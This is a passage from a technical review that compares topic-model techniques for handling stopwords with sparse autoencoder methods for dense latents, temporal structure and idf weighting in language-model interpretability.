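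They also tried two variants. One replaces tf-idf with the inverse of a word's frequency. The other has one stopword topic, nine tf-idf topics and ten topics that favour words from a ready-made list, such as a medical database's list of symptoms and diseases for the autism forums. The table shows how many of the 30 top words per topic were on the standard stop list, and how many had been picked out by experts as important. For the conference abstracts, words from the papers' titles replaced the experts' choices.

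| Method | Stopwords: autism forums | Accident reports | Abstracts | Expert words: autism forums | Accident reports | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LDA | 76% | 39% | 8% | 2% | 4% | 13% |
| Tuned $\alpha$ and $\eta$ | 38% | 37% | 29% | 7% | 20% | 27% |
| Stop list, then tuned $\alpha$ and $\eta$ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 51% | 31% |
| Stopword topic, inverse-frequency prior | 15% | 6% | 3% | 14% | 8% | 16% |
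| Stopword topic, tf-idf prior | 10% | 5% | 4% | 9% | 7% | 24% |
| Stopword topic, tf-idf and keyword priors | 9% | 5% | 3% | 20% | 17% | 48% |

The special priors clearly reduce stopwords. On the autism forums, the tf-idf prior cut them from 76% of top words to 10%. That 10% includes the topic meant to collect stopwords, and in the other 19 topics the figure was 5%. The stopword topic also collected domain-specific stopwords without being given a list. These included "child", "autism", "parent" and "son" on the forums, and "problem", "algorithms", "method" and "data" on the abstracts.

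The ten people marked 71% of the words from ordinary LDA as low-information, 26% after the words on the standard stop list were deleted, and 17% with the tf-idf prior. None of the words in that 26% was on the list, so the figure is a good measure of what a standard list misses.

But fewer stopwords did not always mean more useful words. A stop list with tuned priors gave more expert words than the tf-idf prior on all three corpora, and on the accident reports the difference was 51% to 7%. The ten raters compared the tf-idf prior only with a stop list and untuned priors, which was a weaker competitor. (Fan and colleagues describe tuning as fitting models with different values of $\alpha$ and $\eta$ and keeping the one with the best fit. That is not clearly the same as letting each topic have its own $\alpha_k$, so the second row may not be a test of Wallach and colleagues' prior.)

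The large effect of such weak priors is also surprising. "The" appears in 74% of the 656,972 forum posts, so a random start puts at least 24,000 occurrences of it in each topic, and adding or removing one imaginary occurrence should hardly matter. Yet Fan and colleagues found the results largely insensitive to the scale of the priors, as long as the stopword topic's prior had more total weight than each tf-idf topic's.

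They conclude that a model needs both a place for stopwords and priors that discourage them elsewhere. When all 20 topics had keyword priors and none was set aside for stopwords, 54% of the top words on the forums were stopwords. That model also had no tf-idf topics, so the comparison can't separate the effect of lacking them from the effect of lacking a stopword topic. The earlier arithmetic on "the" gives a better reason to think the separate place is necessary, because LDA assigns the text a much lower probability if no topic can produce the word.

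### The same price for every activation

The L0 penalty, which JumpReLU SAEs usually use, adds a fixed amount $\lambda$ to the loss for each latent that is active on a token. If latent $i$ is active on a share $f_i$ of tokens, the average penalty per token is

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The penalty on a latent is therefore proportional to its activation density. As Smith and colleagues point out, the total penalty depends only on the average density, not on how density is spread across latents. One latent active on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 latents that are each active on one token in a thousand. If the dense latent removes enough error each time it is active, training will keep it. The same is true of TopK, which fixes the average density through $k$.

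Girrbach and Akata's derivation suggests how an unequal prior would behave, though what follows is an inference from their formula that they did not test. Their loss contains the term $\sum_k (1-\alpha_k)\log\theta_k$, which vanishes because they set every $\alpha_k$ to 1. If one latent had an $\alpha_k$ above 1, its term would grow without limit as its share approached zero, so that latent would have to be active on every input. If $\alpha_k$ were below 1, the term would fall without limit as the share approached zero. The loss would then have no minimum, and the latent's share could shrink to zero however useful the latent was.

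Even the patents' stopword topic has a weight of only 0.895, which is below that threshold. This isn't a problem for LDA, because Gibbs sampling adds $\alpha_k$ to a count of words and never searches for the single most probable mixture. So we can't simply copy the Dirichlet weights into an SAE.

A workable version, again an inference, is to give each latent its own prior probability $p_i$ of being active. With Gaussian noise, and ignoring any prior on the strengths, the most probable set of active latents minimises

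$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \sum_{i\ \text{active}} \ln\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

The ordinary L0 penalty is the special case in which all the $p_i$ are equal. The penalty for activating a latent is about 6.9 nats if $p_i$ is 0.001, 0.4 nats if it is 0.4, and zero if it is 0.5. An unequal prior therefore penalizes frequent latents less, much as Wallach and colleagues' prior makes a frequent topic more probable.

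If each latent's sparsity penalty were based on its observed density, a latent that was always active would have no penalty. GPT-2 small's vectors have 768 numbers, so 768 such latents could reconstruct them almost perfectly, and the SAE would no longer be sparse. LDA has some protection against this because topic shares add up to one, so a larger share for the stopword topic leaves less for the others. An SAE would need a limit on the number of latents with a low penalty, which is closer to Fan and colleagues' single stopword topic than to Wallach and colleagues' learned weights.

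### Raising the price of dense latents

Smith and colleagues went the other way and made dense latents more expensive. Their penalty adds a term for the square of each latent's density. In outline it is

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i\left(1 + \frac{f_i}{f_0}\right)$$

where $f_0$ sets the density at which the extra term begins to dominate. If $f_0$ is 10%, a latent active on half of all tokens costs six times as much as under the L0 penalty, while one active on a thousandth of tokens costs 1% more. They kept the ordinary term because a purely squared penalty favours latents that all have about the same density, and it made the rarest latents disappear along with the densest.

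Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated the dense latents and, at the better of two settings, had no noticeable effect on the densities of the others. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the L0 penalty for the same number of active latents, but still compared favourably with TopK SAEs. Automated interpretability scores were mostly better than with the L0 penalty when latents were weighted by density, and showed no clear pattern when they were weighted equally. They had not tested the new SAEs on practical tasks such as steering.

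*Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, reports that under 0.06% of the latents in SAEs of this width, or fewer than 80, are active on more than 10% of tokens. But these latents are active so often that removing them changes what a reader finds on almost every token.

The formula gives some support to Smith and colleagues' worry that the penalty only splits dense latents into rarer ones. With $f_0$ at 10% and $\lambda$ at 1, a single latent active on half of all tokens has a penalty of 3. If two latents divide those tokens evenly, the total penalty is 1.75, and with ten it is 0.75. If all ten had the original decoder direction, the reconstruction could be just as good, and no latent would count as dense. Splitting a latent this way doesn't reduce the L0 penalty. So we can't tell from a density histogram without a dense tail whether the signal is gone, better described, or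 only split among rarer latents.

The method has still spread. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public set of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Their main penalty keeps the number of active latents near a target, and a second penalty acts on dense latents. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, this "prevented the formation of high-frequency features". Users of these SAEs will therefore find few dense latents, but that isn't evidence that Gemma 3 has no dense signals. Sun and colleagues found such signals in Gemma 2, and several had a function.

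### Budgets for tokens and budgets for latents

Dense latents use up places in a TopK SAE. The obvious response is to raise $k$, but that has its own drawback. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents stay active when someone paraphrases a text. They trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with three widths and three values of $k$, and counted a latent as rare if it was active on between 0.5% and 5% of texts.

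A rare latent that was active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase 64.5% of the time with $k = 32$, 59.1% with $k = 64$, and 49.7% with $k = 128$. Dictionary width made almost no difference. Latents active on at least half of the texts stayed active far more often, 99.8% of the time in the smallest SAE and 95.6% in the largest.

Huang and colleagues trace the losses to the cutoff between the last latent to make the top $k$ and the first to miss it. When these two latents have nearly equal scores, a small change in wording can swap them. Their scores were that close on 54% of texts at $k = 128$, compared with 10% at $k = 32$. Some of the losses may occur simply because a larger $k$ admits weaker activations, which are probably less stable. Too small a $k$ also does harm. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) cites two studies in which SAEs with few active latents did worse on practical tasks.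 So neither a small nor a large $k$ compensates well for the places in the top $k$ that dense latents occupy.

A different kind of budget applies to latents instead of tokens. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, let each latent be active on a fixed number of tokens per batch, namely those that match it best. The budgets can be equal, or they can follow a version of Zipf's law in which the latent at rank $i$ gets a number of tokens proportional to

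$$\frac{1}{i + 6.8}.$$

The constant comes from the densities of existing SAEs for GPT-2. In a dictionary of 6,144 latents with Ayonrinde's average density of 0.8%, this formula would allow the most frequent latent to be active on about 94% of tokens and 66 latents to be dense. With equal budgets, every latent would be active on exactly 0.8% of tokens.

The Zipf budgets did more than 10% better than equal budgets on a measure of how well GPT-2 still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. This is probably the closest SAE equivalent to Wallach and colleagues' comparison of equal and unequal priors. However, equal budgets also force latents for rare subjects to be active on tokens where they don't belong. Some of the improvement must come from avoiding this, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of allowing dense latents.

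*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen et al., 2025) likewise divides the latents into groups with different target densities, so common and rare latents don't have to compete under a single sparsity penalty. During training, the method adjusts each latent's encoder bias to keep its density near the target. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, the resulting SAEs reconstructed about as well as TopK SAEs with the same sparsity, and their latents were more consistent across random initializations.

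### A reserved place for dense signals

None of these designs has a fixed set of units for dense signals in the way that Fan and colleagues have a fixed topic for stopwords. The closest is an option in Gemma Scope 2's transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. McDougall and colleagues trained them with and without an extra term:

$$\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

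The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ applies the same linear transformation to every token. It can model the part of the layer's output that depends linearly on its input, so the latents only need to model the rest. An SAE can't use this term as it stands, because it is trained to reconstruct its own input. Setting $W_{\text{skip}}$ to the identity matrix would reconstruct that input perfectly without any latents.

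The remedy would be to restrict the extra path to a few directions. In their retraining experiment, Sun and colleagues removed the dense subspace by subtracting each vector's component in it, $QQ^{\top}x$. An SAE could reconstruct the remainder and then add $QQ^{\top}x$ back. Each unit on this path could take positive or negative values, so about 50 units might replace 100 dense latents, and none of those units would count towards $k$.

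Matryoshka SAEs also make room for frequent latents, but without fixing their number. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs its input several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that contain it. The small group does best if it covers what is common. The post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* predicts that this should help with general, frequent concepts such as parts of speech, which ordinary SAEs tend to split among more specific latents. Gemma Scope 2 also uses a version of this method, so its training encourages general latents while penalising the most frequent ones.

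On balance, reserving a place for dense latents seems a better lesson to take from topic models than penalizing their frequency. Both topic-model methods work by giving common words a place in the model, and Fan and colleagues' penalties on common words come with a topic that can still produce them. A frequency penalty discourages dense latents without providing another way to represent their signal, even though the language model uses at least part of that signal. This argument would be weaker if the rarer latents that replace a dense one each had a clear meaning, which nobody seems to have checked.

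A reserved path is harder to interpret than a stopword topic. A reader can recognize "the, a, of, to" at a glance and move on, but 50 unlabelled numbers for every token may include the model's confidence or the token's place in the sentence, and someone would still have to work out what they mean. For people who only want a readable dictionary to browse, the frequency penalty is simpler and barely worsens reconstruction. For explaining how the model reached a prediction, it is safer to keep the dense signals together, where a researcher can measure their effect, than to let training scatter them among latents that look sparse.

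## Using word order to separate grammar from subject matter

None of the topic-model remedies described so far uses word order, though it is a good clue to which words are grammatical. "The" comes before nouns in texts on any subject, whereas "blood" appears throughout some documents and not at all in others. A topic model from 2004 used this difference to keep stopwords out of its topics without needing a list of them. Some recent SAEs apply a simpler version of this idea by training with a loss that favours latents whose activations stay steady from one token to the next. These SAEs represent subjects better, but there is little evidence that they remove common tokens from the dictionary. Much of what stays steady in a text is also unrelated to its subject.

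### Topics inside a grammar

Griffiths, Steyvers and colleagues combined LDA with a hidden Markov model (HMM) in *Integrating Topics and Syntax*. An HMM generates a text from a sequence of hidden classes. Each class depends on the one before it, and each word comes from the word distribution of its class. The fitted classes tend to resemble parts of speech.

In the composite model, one class has no word distribution of its own. Whenever the sequence reaches that class, the word comes from the document's LDA topics instead. Let class 1 be the one for topics, and let $a_{b,c}$ be the probability that class $c$ follows class $b$. The probability of word $w$ after a word of class $b$ is then

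$$p(w \mid b, \theta) = a_{b,1} \sum_k \theta_k\,\beta_{k,w} + \sum_{c \ge 2} a_{b,c}\,\phi_{c,w}$$

where $\phi_c$ is the word distribution of class $c$. This resembles the formula for a background distribution, except that the weight on the topics now changes from word to word.

For example, one machine learning paper in the data describes how network activity "can control" the properties of a cell, and another is about "adaptive control". The composite model treated "control" as a function word in the first and as a content word in the second. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the topics give "control" a probability of 0.01 and a class of verbs gives it 0.002. If the word after "can" is a verb 80% of the time and a topic word 5% of the time, the chance that "control" came from a topic is about 24%. If the word after "adaptive" is a verb 10% of the time and a topic word 60% of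 the time, the chance is about 97%. The full calculation also uses the class of the next word. A background distribution with a fixed weight would treat both uses alike.

Griffiths and colleagues fitted 200 topics and 20 classes to 13 million tokens of general and educational text, with the stopwords and punctuation left in. In ordinary LDA, one topic began with "the", "blood", a comma, "of" and "body". The matching topic in the composite model began "blood, heart, pressure, body, lungs". The composite model assigned the grammatical words to classes such as "in, for, to, on, with" and "can, would, will, could, may".

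The classes also collected domain-specific stopwords. In 1,713 papers from a machine learning conference, the word list for one class began with "model, algorithm, system, case, problem". The class also contained "network", which was the top word of a topic on neural networks too. A stop list can only delete "network" everywhere or keep it everywhere.

The composite model uses two clues: which words tend to follow which, and how much a word's frequency varies between documents. The second clue explains why "blood" went into a topic while "time" went into a class, along with "way", "years" and "day". The two words fit the same places in a sentence, so word order can't separate them, but "blood" is much more common in some documents than in others.

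### What the composite model gained and lost

The composite model gave both general collections a higher probability than either LDA or an HMM alone, but it was no better at classifying documents. Griffiths and colleagues used the topic mixtures to sort 500 documents into 15 categories, such as editorials and romance fiction. LDA's mixtures gave 51% accuracy, and three versions of the composite model gave 41% to 45%. With more training text, LDA's accuracy was 54% and the composite model's was 46% to 48%. The standard errors are between 4 and 8 percentage points, so the differences could be due to chance.

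They suggest that the composite model had too little data, since only about 20% of the words reached the topics. By comparison, Schofield and colleagues' stop list left more than half, although it didn't have to remove punctuation. Another possible reason is that grammatical words help to identify these categories, if romance fiction uses "she" and "said" more than editorials do.

Griffiths and colleagues did not compare their model with LDA after stopword removal, so we can't tell whether its topics are any cleaner than LDA's would be. Boyd-Graber and Blei, in *Syntactic Topic Models*, object that the model explains each word by either grammar or theme, but not both. In their own model, each word has to suit both its place in the sentence and the themes of its document, which makes the model more expressive but harder to fit.

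### Latents that stay steady

An ordinary SAE's loss treats each token separately, so it can't distinguish a latent that is active throughout a paragraph from one that is active on scattered tokens. Bhalla and colleagues cite the composite model as a motivation for changing this. Their temporal SAE puts 20% of its latents in a high-level group, meant for subject matter, and leaves the other 80% for local detail.

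The loss has three parts. One is the error when the high-level group reconstructs the vector alone, and another is the error when all the latents do so together, as in a Matryoshka SAE. The third part is a contrastive loss, which compares neighbouring tokens. For each of $N$ pairs of neighbours in a batch, let $u_i$ be the high-level activations at one token and $v_i$ those at the token before it. The contrastive loss is

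$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(\cos(u_i, v_i))}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\cos(u_i, v_j))}$$

plus the same expression with the roles of $u$ and $v$ exchanged. It is low when a token's high-level activations resemble those of its neighbour more than those of tokens elsewhere in the batch. A latent for "the" does badly by this measure, because the word before "the" is almost never "the". A latent that is equally active on all text doesn't help either, since it makes every pair more alike. A latent for plant biology does well if it stays active throughout a passage on photosynthesis.

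Bhalla and colleagues trained temporal SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents, 20 of them active per token on average. The temporal SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary SAEs, explaining 75% of the variance on Gemma, compared with 76%, and 94% on Pythia, compared with 95%. Their automated interpretability scores were equal to those of ordinary SAEs on Gemma and slightly lower on Pythia.

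To see what the latents represent, they trained probes (simple classifiers) on the activations for exam questions. The probes predicted a token's subject area, the question it came from, or its part of speech. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs on subject and question, and about as well on part of speech. The table shows how changes to the method affected accuracy on Pythia-160M when the probes could read only five latents.

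| Change to the temporal SAE | Subject | Source question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random earlier token | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Put half the latents in the high-level group | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Put a tenth of the latents in the high-level group | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Penalise differences between neighbours, without contrast | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

The last row suggests that steadiness alone isn't enough, and that much of the effect comes from the comparison with other texts. Similarly, a word in the composite model has to vary between documents to get into a topic.

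### Grammar in both groups

The separation of meaning from grammar is only partial. When Bhalla and colleagues probed the two groups separately, the high-level group was better at identifying subjects, but information about parts of speech was spread equally over both. They plausibly attribute this to the Matryoshka part of the loss, which requires the high-level group to reconstruct each vector as well as it can by itself. Token identity makes up a good part of many vectors, so latents for common tokens improve reconstruction even in the group meant for subjects. In the composite model, by contrast, a topic doesn't have to produce "the", because another class can.

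They complained that too many latents in existing SAEs respond to words like "the", and they list more than 50 latents in one public Matryoshka SAE whose descriptions mention that word. But they give no such count for their own SAEs, so we don't know whether the number fell. Their SAEs still have at least one such latent. When they compared the responses that people had preferred and rejected in a dataset of chatbot conversations, a latent described as "the word the" was among the 15 whose activity differed most. This may be because the rejected responses were longer on average.

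### Learning how long each latent lasts

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* drops the fixed division into two groups. At token $t$, each latent $j$ has an activation $z_{j,t}$, which the encoder computes in the usual way, and a state $s_{j,t}$, which moves part of the way from its previous value towards that activation:

$$s_{j,t} = s_{j,t-1} + (1-\lambda_j)\,\big(z_{j,t} - s_{j,t-1}\big)$$

The decoder reconstructs the vector from the states. Training adjusts each $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 0.999, and a larger value makes the latent change more slowly. After training, most latents changed quickly and a few changed slowly.

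Even the states of slow latents decay fairly quickly. The examples from the slowest 1% on Gemma 2 2B, which include latents for cosmology and ethnic conflict, have $\lambda_j$ between 0.77 and 0.92, so without new activation their states halve within about three to eight tokens. On Pythia-160M, the examples' states halve within two tokens. A state can therefore track a subject for a whole page only if the latent activates again along the way.

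The experiments used the same models, layers and dictionary size as Bhalla and colleagues, and included newly trained temporal SAEs. On Gemma, the persistent and ordinary SAEs each explained 73% of the variance, and the temporal SAE explained 70%. However, the persistent SAE's decoder uses several hundred non-zero states per token. When its decoder was limited to the 20 largest, the persistent SAE explained 69%, compared with 72% for the ordinary SAE.

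In one text spliced together from sentences on four subjects, the average similarity between the persistent SAE's slow states was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects, compared with 0.14 for the temporal SAE's high-level group. This comparison favours the persistent SAE, because averaging over recent tokens makes neighbouring states similar whatever the latents represent. Without the averaging, the difference for the same slow latents was only 0.03. Probes on many spliced texts give stronger evidence, since the slowest latents identified the current subject nearly as well as latents chosen using subject labels.

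Information from earlier tokens does little to help an SAE reconstruct the current vector. When the researchers also let an ordinary SAE use its latents' activations from the previous token, the error fell by less than 1% on both models. This is unsurprising, since the language model has already used the earlier tokens to compute the current vector.

### Slow does not mean semantic

Both methods assume that subjects change slowly and grammar changes fast. But position in a text also changes slowly, and the contrastive loss should favour latents that track it. Neighbouring tokens have almost the same position, while other tokens in the batch usually have different ones, so these latents would help match each token with its neighbour. This follows from the loss formula, but Bhalla and colleagues did not probe for position.

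Temporal Feature Analysis predicts as much of each vector as it can from the preceding tokens, then uses a sparse code for the rest. Lubana and colleagues, who developed the method, found that the predicted part, which changes slowly, carried information about position as well as meaning. On stories, it followed the sequence of events. On 1,000 chatbot conversations, a two-dimensional map of it showed a smooth progression from early to late tokens, and a separation between the user's words and the assistant's. It also captured long-range grammar. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, it linked the words according to the correct reading, while ordinary SAEs followed the misleading one.

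Formatting and style also stay steady across a text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* describes latents for outlines with Roman numerals and for an enthusiastic tone, alongside latents for subjects such as neuroscience. In the first row of the table above, comparing each token with a more distant one made it easier to tell which question a token came from, but no easier to identify the subject. The SAE had apparently learned more about what distinguishes one text from another, which can include names, layout and style.

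Not all subject latents change slowly, either. The turn-averaging paper notes that latents for concepts in ordinary SAEs are often active at scattered positions. In the persistent SAEs, the fast latents were relatively more active on nouns and the slow ones on punctuation and conjunctions. Keeping only the slow latents would therefore discard many that respond to content words. This loss matters when details identify a text. In one test, a language model had to pick out a conversation turn from ten candidates, given only descriptions of the turn's active latents. It succeeded 95% of the time with latents from a token SAE and 74% with latents from a turn-averaged one. LDA had the same weakness with Peter Camejo's name.

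The slow latents' tendency to activate on punctuation also shows where the analogy with stopwords fails. A comma gives a topic model no information about a document's subject, but a language model's vector at a comma or full stop can contain a summary of the words before it. Removing common tokens from an SAE's training data could therefore remove some of the best evidence about the subject.

### Predicting a separate passage

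One way to remove position as a clue is to process neighbouring passages separately, as Wang and colleagues did in Cross-Chunk, a variant of their chunk SAE. They split each document into chunks, ran the language model on each chunk as if it were a new text, and trained the SAE to predict one chunk's average activation from its neighbour's. The position count restarts with every chunk, so the SAE can't use it to tell that two chunks belong together. Details that appear in only one of the chunks don't help with the prediction either.

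They compared Cross-Chunk with a temporal SAE on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a much larger model than those in Bhalla and colleagues' main experiments. The task was to find a chunk's neighbour among chunks of the same length, when the two neighbours shared few words. Cross-Chunk ranked the correct chunk in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the temporal SAE, the better of the two token SAEs they tested. Neighbouring chunks often share a layout and style as well as a subject, so part of this success may still come from formatting.

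A stricter test used passages in which someone abandons a plan and tries another. Wang and colleagues chose one latent per SAE to detect these changes of plan, then rewrote the passages without telltale words such as "wait". The latents from the temporal SAE and the ordinary token SAE each detected fewer than 5% of the rewritten passages. A latent from Mean-Chunk, which reconstructs a chunk's own average activation, detected 66%. Mean-Chunk ignores the order of tokens within a chunk, much as LDA treats a document as a bag of words. It doesn't need this order because the language model already took it into account when computing the activations.

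## Weighting by inverse document frequency

Search engines tell common words from informative ones by counting how many documents contain each word, which is simpler than using word order. They keep "the" but give it a weight close to zero. The same weighting works very well on SAE latents when people use them to search or match texts. There is less evidence that weighting helps when fitting a topic model or training an SAE.

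### Tf-idf and BM25

If $n_w$ of the $N$ documents in a collection contain word $w$, the word's inverse document frequency (idf) is $\ln(N/n_w)$. Its tf-idf score in document $d$ multiplies this by $f_{w,d}$, the number of times the document uses the word:

$$f_{w,d} \times \ln\frac{N}{n_w}$$

Suppose "the" appears in 9,900 of 10,000 documents and "autism" in 100. In a document that uses "the" 60 times and "autism" three times, "the" scores $60 \times \ln(10{,}000/9{,}900)$, or about 0.6, and "autism" scores $3 \times \ln 100$, or about 13.8.

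BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s, adds two refinements. The score of document $d$ for a query $q$ is

$$\sum_{w \in q} \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{N - n_w + 0.5}{n_w + 0.5}\right) \times \frac{f_{w,d}\,(k_1 + 1)}{f_{w,d} + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\ell_d\right)}$$

where $\ell_d$ is the document's length divided by the average length. The first factor is a version of idf. The second grows more and more slowly as a word is repeated, which is called saturation. With the common settings $k_1 = 1.5$ and $b = 0.75$, three uses in a document of average length count 1.67 times as much as one use, and 60 uses count only 2.44 times as much. So "autism" now contributes about 7.7 to the score and "the" about 0.02. The other refinement is length normalisation. In a document twice as long as the average, three uses of a word count 1.33 instead of 1.67, since a long document has more chances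 to use any word.

### Weighted words in LDA

LDA can't take tf-idf scores as its data. Its recipe draws whole words, so a document may contain "the" 60 times or not at all, but never 0.6 times. Fan and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the counts alone and putting tf-idf into the priors. Wilson and Chew (2010), in *Term Weighting Schemes for Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, simply replaced the counts in the Gibbs formula with weighted ones. If $m_w$ is the weight of word $w$, the probability of choosing topic $k$ becomes proportional to

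$$\frac{m_w n_{w,k} + \eta}{\sum_v m_v n_{v,k} + V\eta} \times \Big(\sum_v m_v\, n_{d,v,k} + \alpha\Big)$$

where $n_{d,v,k}$ counts the other uses of word $v$ in document $d$ that are in topic $k$. If all the weights are 1, this is ordinary LDA. If "the" has a low weight, its occurrences do little to make a topic dominant in a document.

Wilson and Chew tried two kinds of weight, both of which depend on a word's share of the tokens and not, as idf does, on the number of documents that contain it. The first is the word's information content, $-\log_2 p(w)$, where $p(w)$ is its share of the corpus. The second is pointwise mutual information (PMI), $\log_2\big(p(w \mid d)/p(w)\big)$, which compares the word's share of one document with its share of the corpus. They set negative PMI values to zero.

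These two weights treat "the" very differently. The earlier document of 1,000 words uses "the" 60 times and "autism" three times. Suppose that "the" makes up 6% of the corpus and "autism" 0.05%. Without weights, "the" counts 20 times as much as "autism". With information weights, the totals are about 244 and 33, so "the" still counts more than seven times as much. With PMI weights, "the" has a total of zero, because the document uses it at the same rate as the corpus, and "autism" has a total of 7.8.

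To justify the weights, Wilson and Chew compare a topic to an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each word. A word with a low weight has small balls, which are less likely to be drawn. But their sampler doesn't fit this urn model. If the balls for "the" are small, a topic needs more of them to produce the 60 uses in the document, so fitting the urn model would raise the topic's share of "the", whereas their sampler lowers it. The method makes more sense as a way to fit a weighted log-probability, in which an occurrence of "the" counts for less than an occurrence of "autism". The fitted topics then no longer predict how often "the" appears, so comparing the model with ordinary LDA on the probability of unseen text would be unfair.

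They compared the models on a translation task instead. They fitted 200 topics to 31,226 short passages of the Bible, joining the Arabic, English, French, Russian and Spanish versions of each passage into one document. Then they estimated topic mixtures for the 114 chapters of the Quran in each language separately, and checked how often a chapter's closest match in another language was its own translation. They repeated the test after splitting words into morphemes, such as stems and endings.

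Wilson and Chew report that accuracy rose from 50.5% to 61.6% with information weights and to 61.2% with PMI. With morphemes, it rose from 54.4% to as much as 68.6%. Unlike the table, these averages include matching each chapter with itself, which always succeeds.

| Weights | Words | Morphemes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 43% |
| Information content | 52% | 55% |
| PMI | 52% | 61% |

The gains are large, although not every pair of languages benefited. Putting information weights on whole words raised accuracy from 7% to 40% in one direction between Arabic and English, but lowered it from 82% to 66% in one direction between English and French. Weighting also changed the topics. Two of the five unweighted topics that Wilson and Chew display consist of words like "the", "of" and "and" in several languages. One PMI topic starts with "under" and its translations, which are also stopwords but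 share a meaning.

They did not compare the weights with a stop list because, they said, there are too many possible lists to test. That's a weak reason, since one ordinary list per language would have shown whether weighting is better than deletion or just easier. Schofield and colleagues' results suggest that deletion would have helped too.

### Latents as search terms

It is easier to weight latents after an SAE has been trained, because there is then no model left to fit. *Latent Terms* describes a search engine that treats latents as words. It starts with a retriever, a language model that other researchers have trained to turn texts into vectors so that a query lies close to the documents that answer it. An SAE with 32,768 latents, 16 of them active per token, learns to reconstruct the retriever's final-layer vectors on 30 billion tokens of educational web text. For each document:

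1. Run the retriever and apply the SAE to the vector at every token.
2. Add up each latent's activations over the whole document, and take the square root of the sum.
3. Use the results as word counts in BM25.

Queries go through the same steps, except that each latent's value in the query multiplies its term in the BM25 sum. Although the SAE was not trained for search, across 15 search datasets the method slightly outperformed the usual way of using a retriever called Nomic, which compares one vector per text (0.526 against 0.521). It clearly outperformed the same approach with an older retriever called Contriever (0.474 against 0.415). BM25 on ordinary words scored 0.419. These scores are nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the most relevant documents come first among the top ten results. With a retriever that keeps a separate vector for each token, the method did worse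 than the retriever's own scoring.

BM25 suits data in which a few terms are everywhere and most are rare, and the latents have roughly this distribution. A group of them is active in a very large share of the documents, like stopwords, and below that group the frequencies fall off less steeply than those of words. *Latent Terms* compares BM25 with a dot product, which multiplies each latent's value in the query by its value in the document and adds up the results:

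| Dataset | BM25 | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| FiQA (finance) | 0.382 | 0.194 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.783 | 0.747 |
| Natural Questions | 0.577 | 0.273 |
| HotpotQA | 0.732 | 0.372 |
| DBpedia | 0.436 | 0.321 |
| Average | 0.582 | 0.381 |

The result was reversed for SPLADE, a retriever whose training already discourages very frequent terms. SPLADE scored 0.568 with a dot product and 0.455 with BM25, so BM25 is not better for all sparse vectors.

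The difference of 0.201 may not come from idf alone, because BM25 also adds saturation and length normalisation. A dot product gives long documents higher scores because their activation sums are larger. If one document is another repeated twice, each of its values is 1.41 times as large after the square root, and so is its dot product with any query. A BM25 score with every idf set to 1 would separate the effect of idf from the other two, but *Latent Terms* does not include one.

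### What idf adds by itself

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) run a cleaner test in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*. Their task is to find an item's counterpart in a different system, such as the same theorem in another proof language. They average each latent's activation over the item's tokens, multiply that average by the latent's idf, and rank the candidates by cosine similarity. They repeat the test without idf and change nothing else. Since cosine similarity ignores vector length, length normalisation can't explain the difference between the two results.

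They used a public SAE for Gemma 2 9B with 131,072 latents, so the results apply to the kind of SAE that interpretability researchers use. Each score below is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a perfect score is 1. The first column shows scores for the language model's own vectors, and the last shows scores for a random dictionary with the same size and sparsity as the SAE.

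| Task | Model's own vectors | Latents, no idf | Latents with idf | Random dictionary with idf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems, Lean to Isabelle | 0.912 | 0.882 | 0.961 | 0.865 |
| Theorems, Lean to HOL Light | 0.539 | 0.493 | 0.898 | 0.349 |
| Theorems, Lean to Metamath | 0.210 | 0.095 | 0.661 | 0.146 |
| Conference terms, Chinese to English | 0.650 | 0.404 | 0.754 | 0.533 |
| Anatomy terms, mouse to human | 0.812 | 0.801 | 0.886 | 0.788 |
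| Programs in seven languages | 0.454 | 0.449 | 0.464 | 0.417 |

Idf improved the score on every task. Without it, the latents mostly did worse than the model's own vectors, from which they were computed. The random dictionary with idf also did worse than those vectors on every task, so the weights help only if the latents correspond to meaningful features.

The gain was greatest where the two notations look least alike. A likely reason is that Yang and colleagues computed idf for the theorems from the list of candidates, though they did not test this separately. A latent for Metamath's notation is active on every Metamath statement, so its weight there is zero. It is a domain-specific stopword, like "invention" in the patents, and idf removes it without a handmade stopword list. In a general collection of text, the same latent would be rare and would get a high weight.

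They also give an example with interpretable latents, in which the task was to match the class "trainstation" in one database with its counterpart in another. With the model's own vectors, a class for automobile engines ranked first and "RailwayStation" fifth. With idf-weighted latents, "RailwayStation" ranked first, and two latents, one for railroads and one for stations, accounted for 93% of its similarity score.

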